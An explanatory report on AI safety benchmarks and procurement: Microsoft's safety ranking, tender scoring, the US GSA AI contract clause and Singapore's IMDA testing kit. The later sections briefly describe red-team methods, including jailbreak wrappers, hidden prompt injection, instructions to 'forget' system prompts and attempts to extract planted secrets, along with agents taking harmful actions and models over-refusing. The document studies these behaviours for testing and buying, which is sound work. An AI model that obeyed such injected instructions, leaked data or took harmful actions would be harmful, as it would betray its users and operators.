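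Microsoft's safety ranking covers some offensive content and some severe but rare risks, but it omits data leakage and unsafe actions. It also omits ordinary factual errors, because its disinformation requests test only whether a model will write falsehoods when asked. Microsoft lists its truthfulness results under "groundedness", outside safety, and counts a test of agents using tools towards its quality score. Over-refusal does not affect the safety ranking.

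Microsoft's safety ranking tests models with harmful requests that are easier to resist than they could be. The original test, described in Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, wraps its requests in 16 methods of attack. Microsoft sends them directly, so its "attack success rate" is the share of plain requests that a model fulfils. Microsoft also turns its content filters off, which is a fair way to compare the models themselves. But a customer's product may be safer than the ranking suggests if the filters stay on, or more dangerous if its users know how to jailbreak the model.

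ToxiGen and WMDP scores are also easy to misread. A high WMDP score is a bad result. A high ToxiGen score doesn't guarantee inoffensive output, because a model can be good at recognising hate speech and still write it.

Microsoft had a reasonable case for relying on HarmBench, because one demanding test can be more informative than an average that includes easy ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives results for six models on five tests. On HarmBench, scores ranged from 0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 to 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5, while on each of the other four tests the best and worst scores were no more than 0.08 apart. Averaging all five tests narrowed the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 from 0.58 to 0.14. However, Stanford AIMS now marks HarmBench as saturated, which usually means the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish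 them.

Microsoft warns in its technical documentation that no single open benchmark can represent the full safety of a system, and that benchmark results may overstate or understate a model's safety in real use. In a notice about its evaluation tools, it tells customers to run their own safety tests whichever model they choose. It adds that it has not evaluated the models in its catalogue that it doesn't sell directly, including Anthropic's.

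Microsoft's training material for customers is less careful. According to *Select models using benchmarks*, safety metrics "ensure models don't generate harmful, biased, or inappropriate content". No metric can ensure that, and a buyer who took the course without reading the technical pages could easily expect too much. Buyers may also be confused because a higher safety score is better in Microsoft's catalogue instructions, while a lower attack success rate is better in its description of the method. Both are correct if Microsoft converts one into the other, but a buyer who copied the wrong column into a spreadsheet would rank the models backwards.

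Liu suggests using the data more sensibly, by choosing the highest-quality model that meets a minimum level of safety. The customer can use the HarmBench result to rule out models below that minimum, then examine the rest for other failures.

### Requirements and bids

Official guidance often gives buyers more terms than they can use when writing their requirements. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy that English councils might consult when buying AI. They contained more than 50 terms connected with benefit to society, including 14 related to fairness and eight to transparency. Some documents used these terms interchangeably, and some terms had no clear definition. A council that copies "fair, safe and transparent" into a tender therefore lets each bidder decide what the words mean.

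The institute also found little practical advice on questioning suppliers, such as how to request data for testing. Its follow-up, *Spending wisely* (2024), identified further obstacles, including a lack of agreed contract terms and of specific guidance on AI in Britain's new Procurement Act, according to Say (2024). The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* has since given councils questions to ask suppliers, mostly about equality and data protection.

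Without such prompts, buyers can miss a kind of failure completely. One of the American cities bought a chatbot without considering hallucinations, and an employee told Johnson and colleagues that inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the supplier. In several cases from the interviews, suppliers did not give basic information unless the city asked for it.

Some cities asked suppliers to complete a questionnaire on training data, test conditions and performance from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. Many suppliers declined to complete it or to answer similar questions, often saying the information was their intellectual property. When suppliers replied, staff struggled to interpret the figures. A privacy specialist, given the pseudonym Jennifer, described asking for a statistical measure of accuracy and then wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is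 good?" The schemes that supplied the questions had deliberately left each city to set its own thresholds.

This weakness of detailed questionnaires helps explain why several employees wanted somebody else to vet products, perhaps through independent certification. A certificate comes with a pass mark, so the buyer does not have to set one. But a supplier's refusal to answer can be informative when staff have the authority to act on it. Rebecca, an IT director, turned down a supplier that called its performance data "proprietary", which her city's policy treated as an unacceptable answer. In other cities, the people who reviewed AI could not stop a purchase.

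The certificate bidders are most likely to offer is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor checks whether an organisation has a system for identifying risks, assigning responsibility and overseeing its use of AI. iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a recent standard intended to make such auditors competent and consistent.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management process, and only for the services it lists. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its certificate applies to a specified set of services and does not automatically certify its customers. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this focus on an organisation's practices with the EU's AI Act, which deals with individual systems and product safety. The certification company BSI tells customers that the standard does not guarantee compliance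 with any single regulation.

Marketing for the certificates, however, uses the broad safety label again. DNV, another certifier, promises in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* that a certificate will demonstrate a company's "commitment to safe, responsible and ethical" AI. A company can have that commitment even if its AI has a high error rate. The software vendor Aguardic says that a certified company's model can still hallucinate or leak data, and that some auditors accept written procedures where others want technical evidence. Aguardic's account comes from a commercial blog, but it is consistent with what certifiers say about the standard.

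The certificate could still be useful to the council buying a refund agent, because a company that has documented its risks should find it easier to answer questions about them. The council could ask to see the supplier's assessment of unsafe actions. It should first check that the certificate covers the agent, since the supplier may have earned it for an office chatbot.

### Scoring: a tender with 20 points for safety

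Several people usually score the bids. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees gave each bid between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three suppliers for a demonstration. A buyer that simply adds such points together is using compensatory scoring, the same method used to produce a composite safety score.

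Suppose the council awards 40 points for price, 40 for service and 20 for safety. It tests for each of the four kinds of failure and gives each up to 5 safety points. A bidder whose agent avoids harmful steps in 60% of simulated tasks gets 3 of the 5 points for unsafe action. The lowest price earns all 40 price points, and a higher price earns proportionately fewer. Two invented companies bid, Alder at £400,000 and Birch at £350,000.

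| | Maximum | Alder | Birch | Birch with a better filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 40 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Service | 40 | 31 | 28 | 28 |
| Factual error | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Offensive content | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Data leakage | 5 | 4.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe action | 5 | 4.75 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 82.5 | 82 | **84** |

Alder would win by half a point. But the council has published its scoring rules, and Birch has £20,000 to spend on its product before it bids. A better filter would raise its result for offensive content by one percentage point for every £500. Improving its result for unsafe actions would cost £10,000 per percentage point, because Birch would have to redesign the agent's permissions and add human approval. Each percentage point on either result is worth 0.05 tender points, so the £20,000 would add 2 tender points if spent on the filter, or 0.1 if spent on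 safer actions.

Birch buys the filter, keeps its price the same and wins 84 to 82.5. The council gets an agent that passed every test for offensive content but took a harmful step in 40% of the simulated tasks.

A minimum pass rate for unsafe actions would solve this, but giving safety more weight would not. If the council doubled safety to 40 points and cut price and service to 30 each, Birch would still win, by 83 to 82.5, because the filter would also earn twice as many points. If the council instead required a 90% pass rate for unsafe actions, Birch's 60% would disqualify it and Alder would win. Birch could reach the minimum only by spending £300,000, nearly the full price of the contract, so it might not bid. The main drawback of a demanding minimum is that it can leave the buyer with a single bidder, which then has little reason to keep its price down.

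The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of a related problem in 1991. They were interested in employees who have several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. In a simple version with a supplier in place of the employee, the supplier puts effort e₁ and e₂ into two tasks and earns p₁ and p₂ for each unit. Its cost is

C = ½e₁² + ½e₂² + k × e₁ × e₂

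where k, between 0 and 1, represents how much the tasks compete for the same engineers. A supplier that maximises its earnings minus this cost will choose

e₂ = (p₂ − k × p₁) ÷ (1 − k²)

as long as the result is not negative. The formula for e₁ is the same with the two rewards swapped. Effort on the second task therefore falls when the buyer pays more for the first. If k is 0.5 and both rewards are 1, the supplier puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. If the reward for the first task rises to 1.5, effort on it doubles to 1.33 and effort on the second halves to 0.33, even though the second task pays as well as before. And if the second task earns nothing because nobody measures it, the supplier does none of it.

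Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do better to reward other tasks only weakly, or even pay a fixed wage. The council's tender had a slightly different problem, because it measured all four failures but rewarded improvements equally even though their costs differed greatly. Their conclusion applies more directly to Microsoft's ranking, which rewards a developer when its model refuses harmful requests but gives no credit for preventing leaks.

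Real suppliers have other reasons to prevent leaks, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. Work on one task may also help with the other, since narrower permissions reduce both leaks and unsafe actions. In that case k would be negative, and a reward for one task would increase effort on both. It is unknown whether any developer has moved engineers from one failure to another because of Microsoft's ranking.

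### Contract and monitoring

Buyers can correct some of these problems in the contract, but few seem to do so. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate. Only 3.0% dealt with cybersecurity, 5.3% with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These percentages are a poor measure of how strong the provisions are, since one sentence that makes the supplier pay for a leak could protect the buyer more than several pages about transparency. But some of these contracts last ten years or more, so an omission can remain through several generations of the product. Federal agencies have separate contract rules for language models.

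Kim and Kesari want states to require a fact sheet from the supplier before awarding or renewing a contract. That would give a city more leverage than a voluntary questionnaire, at least with suppliers that need its business.

Contracts are also harder to write when buyers must sign before they can use the system, as the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied often had to. Three employees regretted terms whose importance became clear only after something had gone wrong. When one city could not reach its supplier, it discovered that it was entitled to five support calls.

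Monitoring often fell to the buyer as well. Hana, an IT analyst, worked for a city that had bought a gunshot detection system. The supplier provided no performance reports or advice on producing them, so her department devised its own measures. Several other employees thought suppliers should do this work, although suppliers have a reason not to publicise bad results. Suppliers also added AI features to software that cities already used, sometimes with no way to switch them off. A safety score from the original purchase would not cover features added later.

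### Whether labels change people's choices

Experiments suggest that labels affect how people feel about AI. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to consider one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated each system before and after learning that it had earned the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss certificate. In the high-stakes cases, average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100, and willingness to use the system rose from 53 to 61. The increases were smaller in the low-stakes cases.

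The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. "Reliability" here means matters such as keeping the service running, and the label does not report accuracy. The certificate therefore increased trust among people considering a medical system without showing how often its diagnoses were right. Some of Scharowski and colleagues' 12 interviewees noticed the gap and warned of "blind trust". Only two of the 12 thought "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. The survey had no comparison group that gave second ratings without seeing a label, so part of the increase in trust may reflect participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted.

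Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a label much closer to a composite score. She showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light grade that combined seven criteria. Better grades increased trust, intention to use the product and how much people thought it was worth. Participants treated unlabelled products much like those with a middling grade, so a poor product might do better with no label than with an accurate one.

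In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted an unlabelled system less after seeing a labelled one. If procurement officers react the same way, one bidder's certificate could count against a rival that is just as good but has not paid for an audit.

None of these experiments involved procurement officers or a real purchase, and a committee with a scoring sheet may behave differently from someone imagining a fridge purchase. Johnson and colleagues studied real buyers but did not measure whether a safety score affected who won a contract. Microsoft's announcement and documentation do not report whether customers chose different models after the ranking appeared. The claim that safety labels skew purchases therefore lacks direct evidence and rests on incentives, consumer experiments and interviews about questions that buyers failed to ask. Researchers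 could test it fairly cheaply by giving procurement officers identical bids, with a label on some copies and separate results on others.

### Buyers who cannot test everything

A small organisation could reasonably argue that it has to rely on a label because it can't test for rare failures itself. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one task in 100, a tester needs to run about 300 representative tasks without seeing it. A small council could manage that, but not the roughly 300,000 tasks needed for a failure that occurs once in 100,000, like the destroyed database in the earlier example of expected loss.

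Without a label, such a council might choose no more carefully, relying on price and a salesperson's demonstration. Such demonstrations shaped many of the cities' ideas about what AI could do. Five of the seven cities could not build their own AI systems, and employees in smaller cities were less likely to know where to find help. For these cities, checking Microsoft's ranking takes little effort, and a very low position is a sensible reason to reject a model because it means the model often complies with plainly harmful requests.

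The city that forgot to ask about hallucinations needed somebody to raise the subject, and a chatbot with a perfect HarmBench score would have protected it no better. Machirori, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, has proposed independent advisers for councils with few resources, and these advisers could raise such subjects. Governments can also share the work of negotiating by adopting a contract that one of them has already agreed, although Kim and Kesari point out that this locks many places into the same terms, including any mistakes.

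A council with only a few days can still supplement a safety label with its own checks and precautions. It could ask the chatbot 300 real questions from residents and check the answers, which would reveal any common factual errors. It could also deny the agent permission to delete records, since it cannot measure how often the agent would delete them.

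## United States federal contract rules for language models

The United States government buys enough software to set its own contract terms. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. That December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues management instructions to agencies, explained how to apply them in memorandum M-26-04. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, then spent much of 2026 drafting a standard clause, 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and the Pentagon issued its own guidance the next day.

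*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) restates the order's two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

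The name "Unbiased AI Principles" covers two failures, inaccuracy and partisanship. The nonexistent football match in Copilot's output would have breached the truth-seeking principle, but it favoured no ideology. A reply could also be true in every sentence and still be partisan, if it listed only one party's failures.

The principles can also conflict. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* made this criticism of GSA's first draft. M-26-04 suggests testing for bias with pairs of prompts on political topics. An evaluator might ask whether a Republican senator's claim about unemployment is correct, then ask the same about a Democrat's. If one claim is right and the other wrong, a truthful model must answer differently, and an evaluator who only counted favourable replies would record a bias. A model that refused both questions would appear neutral but give the user no information.

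### What M-26-04 asks suppliers for

Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's summary of matters such as training, known risks and test results
- tutorials, guides or similar help for users
- a way for users to report answers that breach the principles

Large developers usually have the first three documents already, and a general email inbox would satisfy the fourth requirement. Suppliers can meet this minimum easily, but an agency may learn little from it. A card can include results on leaks, weapons knowledge or agent behaviour if the developer chose to test for them and publish the results. Its only bias result may be a BBQ score, which would not show whether the model favours a political party.

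Agencies may ask for more if the planned use justifies it. M-26-04 suggests questions about how the developer trained and evaluated the model, what controls the customer gets and what a reseller has changed. One question is about the types of output that content filters restrict. Another is about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but it covers red teaming only as protection against "incidents of bias in generated output". None of the suggested questions covers whether a red team could make the model reveal another customer's records, delete files or help with a weapon.

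M-26-04 is narrow because it carries out an order about truthfulness and ideology, and it directs agencies to keep any extra requests relevant to those subjects. OMB has separate memoranda on buying and using AI, one of which requires impact assessments, so an agency that follows all of them should consider more kinds of failure. But the stated purpose of M-26-04 is to promote "trustworthy" AI. An official who collected every document it suggests could reasonably think that a model had passed a general check, even without asking what an agent built on that model was allowed to delete.

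Vought concedes in a footnote that the principles do not matter equally for every use. He writes that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents for a security team. The importance of failures that M-26-04 leaves out also depends on the use. If the tool could also shut down servers, its operators might worry more about a mistaken shutdown than about a violation of either principle.

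M-26-04 tells agencies to make its requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a breach. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the requirements to those systems where practicable. The memo will expire in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### Detailed rules for data and one word for safety

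GSA's clause is mainly about protecting government data, and its data rules are much more exact than its performance rules. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), prohibited suppliers from training models on government data for other purposes and allowed their staff to view the data only when strictly necessary. Suppliers had to log and justify each viewing, keep the data separate from other customers' data, delete it at the end of the contract and certify the deletion in writing. They also had to report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery and then send daily updates. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, list most of these duties as surviving in the June draft.

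An auditor could check most of those duties by examining records and computer systems. It is much harder to know what would satisfy the clause's testing provision. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final version, which reserves the government's right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government".

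"Safety" is listed beside bias and truthfulness, so it presumably means something else, but the list does not define it. It could mean refusing to help with weapons, avoiding insults or stopping an agent from deleting files. The March draft defined 12 terms, four of them for kinds of data, but not safety, bias or truthfulness. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists five newly defined terms in the final version: three for types of open model or component, one for information that reveals how the government works, and "subcontractor".

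Unsafe actions are hard to cover in a clause about data. The final version expressly covers agentic systems, but both drafts treated any "action" that a system produced as a "data output". Under that definition, when an agent deletes a file, the deletion is itself government data. The March draft also required safeguards against the loss or destruction of government data, so an agent that erased an agency's database might put its supplier in breach, provided the contents counted as government data. That rule would be harder to apply to an agent that paid the wrong person. The draft's most relevant protection was its human oversight section, which required a way for officials to intervene and a summary of the agent's intermediate steps.

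Leaving "safety" undefined has advantages. A definition written in 2026 could soon be out of date, as NIST's 2024 list of risks was once agents came into wide use. The March draft also let the government withhold its tests, which would make it harder for a supplier to train a model to pass them. But a supplier can't know in advance what its product has to do, and two agencies can test for different things and call them both "safety".

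### How the wording changed

GSA published its drafts on 6 March and 17 June 2026 and released the final text in late September. The table compares the terms that matter most for performance.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | When a language model processes government data, except for incidental uses and common products such as word processors | When the government buys a product with a language model as a material feature, including document tools, and its data goes in or out |
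| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Supplier must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" to put accuracy first |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts"; names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma | Supplier must ensure it; no example of dogma | Duty mostly removed, but the government may still test for ideological content |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
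| Supplier's liability for the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage that the contracting officer chooses | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Responsibility for other companies | Full responsibility for their compliance | "Due diligence" in choosing and overseeing them | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors |

The March draft also prohibited a system from refusing "to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies, and it allowed the government to use the system for any lawful purpose. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), this would limit filters and other guardrails that go beyond legal requirements. GSA dropped both terms in June.

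Pullin and colleagues pointed out that the June draft was stricter in one respect. It dropped the words "commercial efforts", so a supplier could no longer excuse a breach by citing ordinary commercial practice. Both drafts made the supplier pay removal costs when the government ended a contract over the Unbiased AI Principles. The clause did not impose that cost for a leak, although a leak could have other consequences.

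The final text requires suppliers to try to be truthful rather than guarantee it, which is more realistic, but it still gives no way to measure the result. Suppliers must both prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. An agency could cite the first requirement to prefer Claude Opus 5.5, which gave more correct answers in Artificial Analysis's October results, or the second to prefer Gemini 4 Argon, which guessed far less.

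### A stricter content filter

Reducing one failure can increase another, and the clause partly allows for this. A supplier has seven calendar days to report any material change that materially increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or reduces the output's performance or truthfulness. Both drafts required the report to describe any new "trade-offs".

Suppose a federal health agency uses a chatbot to answer questions from the public, and the supplier tightens the chatbot's filter for sexual content. Offensive replies fall from 2% to 0.5%. But the filter also cuts passages from answers about subjects such as sexually transmitted infections, so the share of factual answers that omit something important rises from 4% to 7%.

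| Duty | Does the new filter trigger it? |
| --- | --- |
| Report weaker guardrails | No, because the filter is stricter |
| Report worse performance or truthfulness | Probably, if the agency would consider the rise from 4% to 7% material |
| Report more biased output | Only if the missing passages affect some groups more than others |
| Make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy | Always applies, but the supplier may argue that the filter was reasonable |
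| Report a material violation within 72 hours | Only if the supplier has breached the clause |
| Protect government data | Always applies, but the filter does not affect it |

The duty to report works fairly well here. The supplier cannot avoid reporting by arguing that the fall in offensive replies outweighs the rise in incomplete answers, as it could if the clause used a composite score. It would also have to report the reverse change, because loosening the filter would weaken a guardrail. However, the clause does not define "material", so a supplier that considers three percentage points trivial may not report the change.

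After receiving the report, the agency has to decide which version it prefers, and the clause gives it little guidance. The clause does not rank completeness against offensiveness or set a minimum for either. It comes closest with an instruction to "prioritize" accuracy on factual questions, but it does not specify over what. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty does not suit this case well either, because the medical facts that the filter removed are certain. The government could suspend the chatbot for incomplete answers, or insist on the old filter and later suspend the chatbot for being offensive.

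The March draft in effect ranked avoiding refusals above preventing offensive replies. If the missing passages amounted to a refusal based on the supplier's own policy, the supplier would have breached the rule against refusals, however many offensive replies the filter prevented. The rule would have given the health agency its complete answers, but it would also have applied to a filter that blocked instructions for making a nerve agent, unless some law required the filter. GSA avoided this result by dropping the rule, which left the choice to each agency.

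The agency may also never receive a report. Many federal contractors resell or adapt a model that another company developed. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such a contractor often won't know about a change unless the developer publishes release notes. The contractor could test for changes itself, but a small test might not show whether the model had changed. If the share of incomplete answers rose from 4% to 7% in a 300-question test, the count would rise from 12 to 21, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. With 1,000 questions, chance would produce a difference of at least three percentage points only about three times in 1,000.

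### Objections and revisions

The Coalition, which represents companies that sell to the government, objected most persuasively to the words "must be truthful" in the June draft. It argued that no available model can guarantee truthful answers and that every supplier would therefore be in breach from the first day. It also called "neutral, nonpartisan" subjective and untestable, and asked GSA for objective criteria or an established evaluation framework. Companies that adapt other firms' models complained that they could be liable for the political slant of a model they had not trained.

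Some of the Coalition's proposals would have brought back broad labels. It wanted contractors to be able to rely on model developers' existing certificates, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These certificates cover information security, so they could support a claim about protecting data but not one about truthfulness. The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate directly with the leading AI companies and publish a list of accepted ones. That would spare small contractors a negotiation they can't win, but buyers would have to remember what GSA had accepted each company for.

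Other large suppliers had similar complaints. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections, including to the Unbiased AI Principles. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, asked for time to phase the clause in. All of them would have borne the cost of a strict clause, but lawyers and civil liberties groups with less at stake objected to some of the same wording.

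For *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) interviewed several experts after GSA published the final text. The title came from Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. She thought the revisions reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", but noted that GSA could not ignore an executive order. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could use the phrase to reject a supplier whose content they disliked.

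Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought that officials could still misuse the new wording about accuracy and objectivity, but that the shorter clause gave them less opportunity to do so. Because the terms are undefined, a supplier can't tell what it has to do, and an official with a political motive can present an objection to a model's opinions as a finding about its quality.

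GSA showed some willingness to revise the clause. When it published the June draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), it said it wanted comments before acting because the subject was complex. It received more than 75 comments that summer. A spokesperson told Will that the final changes would reduce duplicated compliance work, clarify suppliers' obligations and make the clause more workable commercially. At a hearing in July, a vice president of the contractor SAIC had already credited the June draft with "meaningful movement" on these points, according to Washington Technology's *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026).

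GSA also protected suppliers against arbitrary findings. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says that the June draft required the government to give a supplier written notice of a breach of the principles and a chance to correct it before the supplier became liable for removal costs. The government also had to disclose enough information for the supplier to understand the finding. The final 25% cap makes these costs more predictable, since a supplier with a $2 million order now risks at most $500,000. But GSA widened the power to suspend a model, which no longer requires an unresolved performance problem.

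The clause still requires suppliers to provide, on request, documents and testing methods connected with the principles. GSA has deleted the list of principles, so a supplier would have to look them up in the executive order or M-26-04.

### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon still uses the principles openly. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's 20 October memorandum describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and provides three templates. Officials use the first to choose which information they need for a particular purchase, the second tells bidders what documents to submit, and the third contains contract wording.

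A company selling one model to both a civilian agency and the army may therefore promise "reasonable efforts" on accuracy under GSA's clause and accept separate terms on ideological neutrality under the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's approach is more flexible because its departments can adapt the templates to the context and risk of each purchase, which follows the logic of Vought's footnote about the cybersecurity tool. But the templates exist to enforce the two principles, so officials who adapt them are still deciding how much to ask about truthfulness and neutrality. They would have to address leaks or an agent's permissions outside the templates.

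### Testing and actual purchases

GSA's clause lets the government use test results in purchasing decisions. Under the March draft, suppliers had to provide tools for automatically running the government's benchmarks on the system that officials used. The results would be better evidence than Microsoft's safety ranking because they reflect the product's own filters and settings. The tests would also detect the new filter in the health agency's chatbot if the agency chose to test for complete answers.

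Outsiders may find it hard to learn how agencies use this power. The March draft classed the tests and methods as government data and did not require officials to share the results, even with the supplier. A council considering the same product might never learn that a federal agency had found it unreliable. The clause is also new. Contracting officers could use it from late September and had to include it in new contracts from 19 October. GSA planned to add it to its largest set of standing contracts on 6 November.

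The federal government's best-known dispute with an AI supplier in 2026 concerned the supplier's limits on use, not an agency's test results. The Next Web reported in October that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the March draft just after that break, which may help explain the draft's rule against refusals. Both sides could have called their position "safe", since Anthropic wanted to prevent certain uses and the government wanted a supplier that could not interfere with its work.

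GSA adopted the clause as a "deviation", a policy that applies until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal regulation. A formal process with another round of public comments is still to come. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommended that private buyers copy the clause's structure of notice of a new model, early access to it and a right to test it. Under the March draft, suppliers were to make reasonable efforts to run the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 before a minor one. That would be long enough for an agency to put 1,000 questions to both models. But the period applied only to a successor model, so the health agency would probably have to test its chatbot's new filter after the public had started using it.

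## Safety testing checklists in Singapore and China

GSA's clause lets American agencies test a model for "safety" but leaves them to define the word. Singapore and China have published checklists that define it. The checklists give companies questions to ask a system and criteria for judging the answers, which NIST's lists of risks do not. Singapore asks each company to set its own pass mark for each risk, while China sets national pass marks, but the main Chinese mark covers 31 risks together.

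### Singapore's five tests

In 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, consulted on a draft covering four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (messages written to defeat a system's safeguards). IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) adds a fifth, bias in decision making. The kit is voluntary and applies to finished applications built on language models, so a company tests its product with the filters, instructions and documents that customers will use. Microsoft, by contrast, tests models with the filters off for its safety ranking.

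For hallucination, testers write questions with expected answers, break each of the product's answers into separate claims, and calculate two figures:

precision = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

completeness = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the expected answer

Suppose a resident asks a council's chatbot how to get a parking refund, and a full answer would make eight claims. The chatbot makes five, of which four are correct. Its precision is 80% (four of the five claims it made), and its completeness is 50% (four of the eight it should have made). IMDA suggests that a company may care more about precision, because a user can ask a follow-up question about anything missing. If nobody has written expected answers, testers can check whether the product's source documents support each claim. Testers should also ask questions outside the product's subject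 to check that it declines to answer them.

The kit recommends testing a product's parts when the product fails. IMDA compares a chatbot that looks up documents before answering to a student in an open-book exam, who may have opened the wrong chapter or misread the right one. An engineer would fix the first fault by improving the search and the second by improving the instructions, so even "hallucination" can be too broad a label for someone trying to fix the fault.

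The kit has two tests for biased decisions. One compares error rates between groups, and the other changes one detail that should not matter, such as the sex on a CV, to see whether the decision changes. A case study of a Taiwanese recruitment tool used the American "four-fifths rule", under which a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the reference group's. If employers hire 50 of 100 applicants from the reference group and 30 of 100 from another, the second rate is 60% of the first and falls short of the rule. IMDA warns that no system can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, so an employer has to decide, for example, whether it is worse to miss good candidates or to accept weak ones.

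Undesirable content includes hate, encouragement of self-harm, sexual exploitation of children, help with weapons and anything the company's own policies forbid. IMDA recommends AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, for content considered harmful in Western countries. IMDA is also developing a benchmark for Singapore and meanwhile suggests one that includes Singlish, the local form of English. Testers count how often the product produces undesirable content and how many messages they need to send to get it. They also check whether the product refuses harmless requests.

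No public benchmark can test properly for data leakage, because the result depends on which records the product can access. Testers can plant a made-up secret in the product's documents and try to extract it. The kit recommends recording how often the product discloses sensitive data and, separately, how often it tries to. A chatbot that agrees to reveal a customer's address but gives the wrong one hasn't leaked any data, but it may leak the real address next time.

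To test adversarial prompts, testers combine an attack method, such as telling the product to forget its instructions, with a goal, such as obtaining a credit card number. They may send the attack directly or hide it in a document, like the white text in the supplier's file. A successful attack causes one of the other failures, so a company that adds up its results could count one leak twice.

### Thresholds that depend on the use

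IMDA does not combine the five results into a score. It also rejects a universal pass mark, because an invented detail does little harm in a poem but could injure a patient. Each company sets a threshold for each risk before testing, so that it can't quietly lower the standard after seeing the results. It may revise a threshold if it documents the evidence. The company can base a threshold on the performance of the staff who did the job before, similar products, the underlying model or the product's previous version.

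The kit also recommends minimum standards, which it calls "hard-gates", for severe or irreversible harm. The company should accept no failures in tests for illegal material, such as terrorist content or sexual content involving children, or in tests on subjects such as self-harm.

A product that passes such a test may still fail in use. The kit suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If a product passes all of 50 representative prompts, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. With 200 prompts, the upper limit is about 1.5%. IMDA acknowledges that rare failures may remain, and says a pass shows only that the developer has dealt with the known examples.

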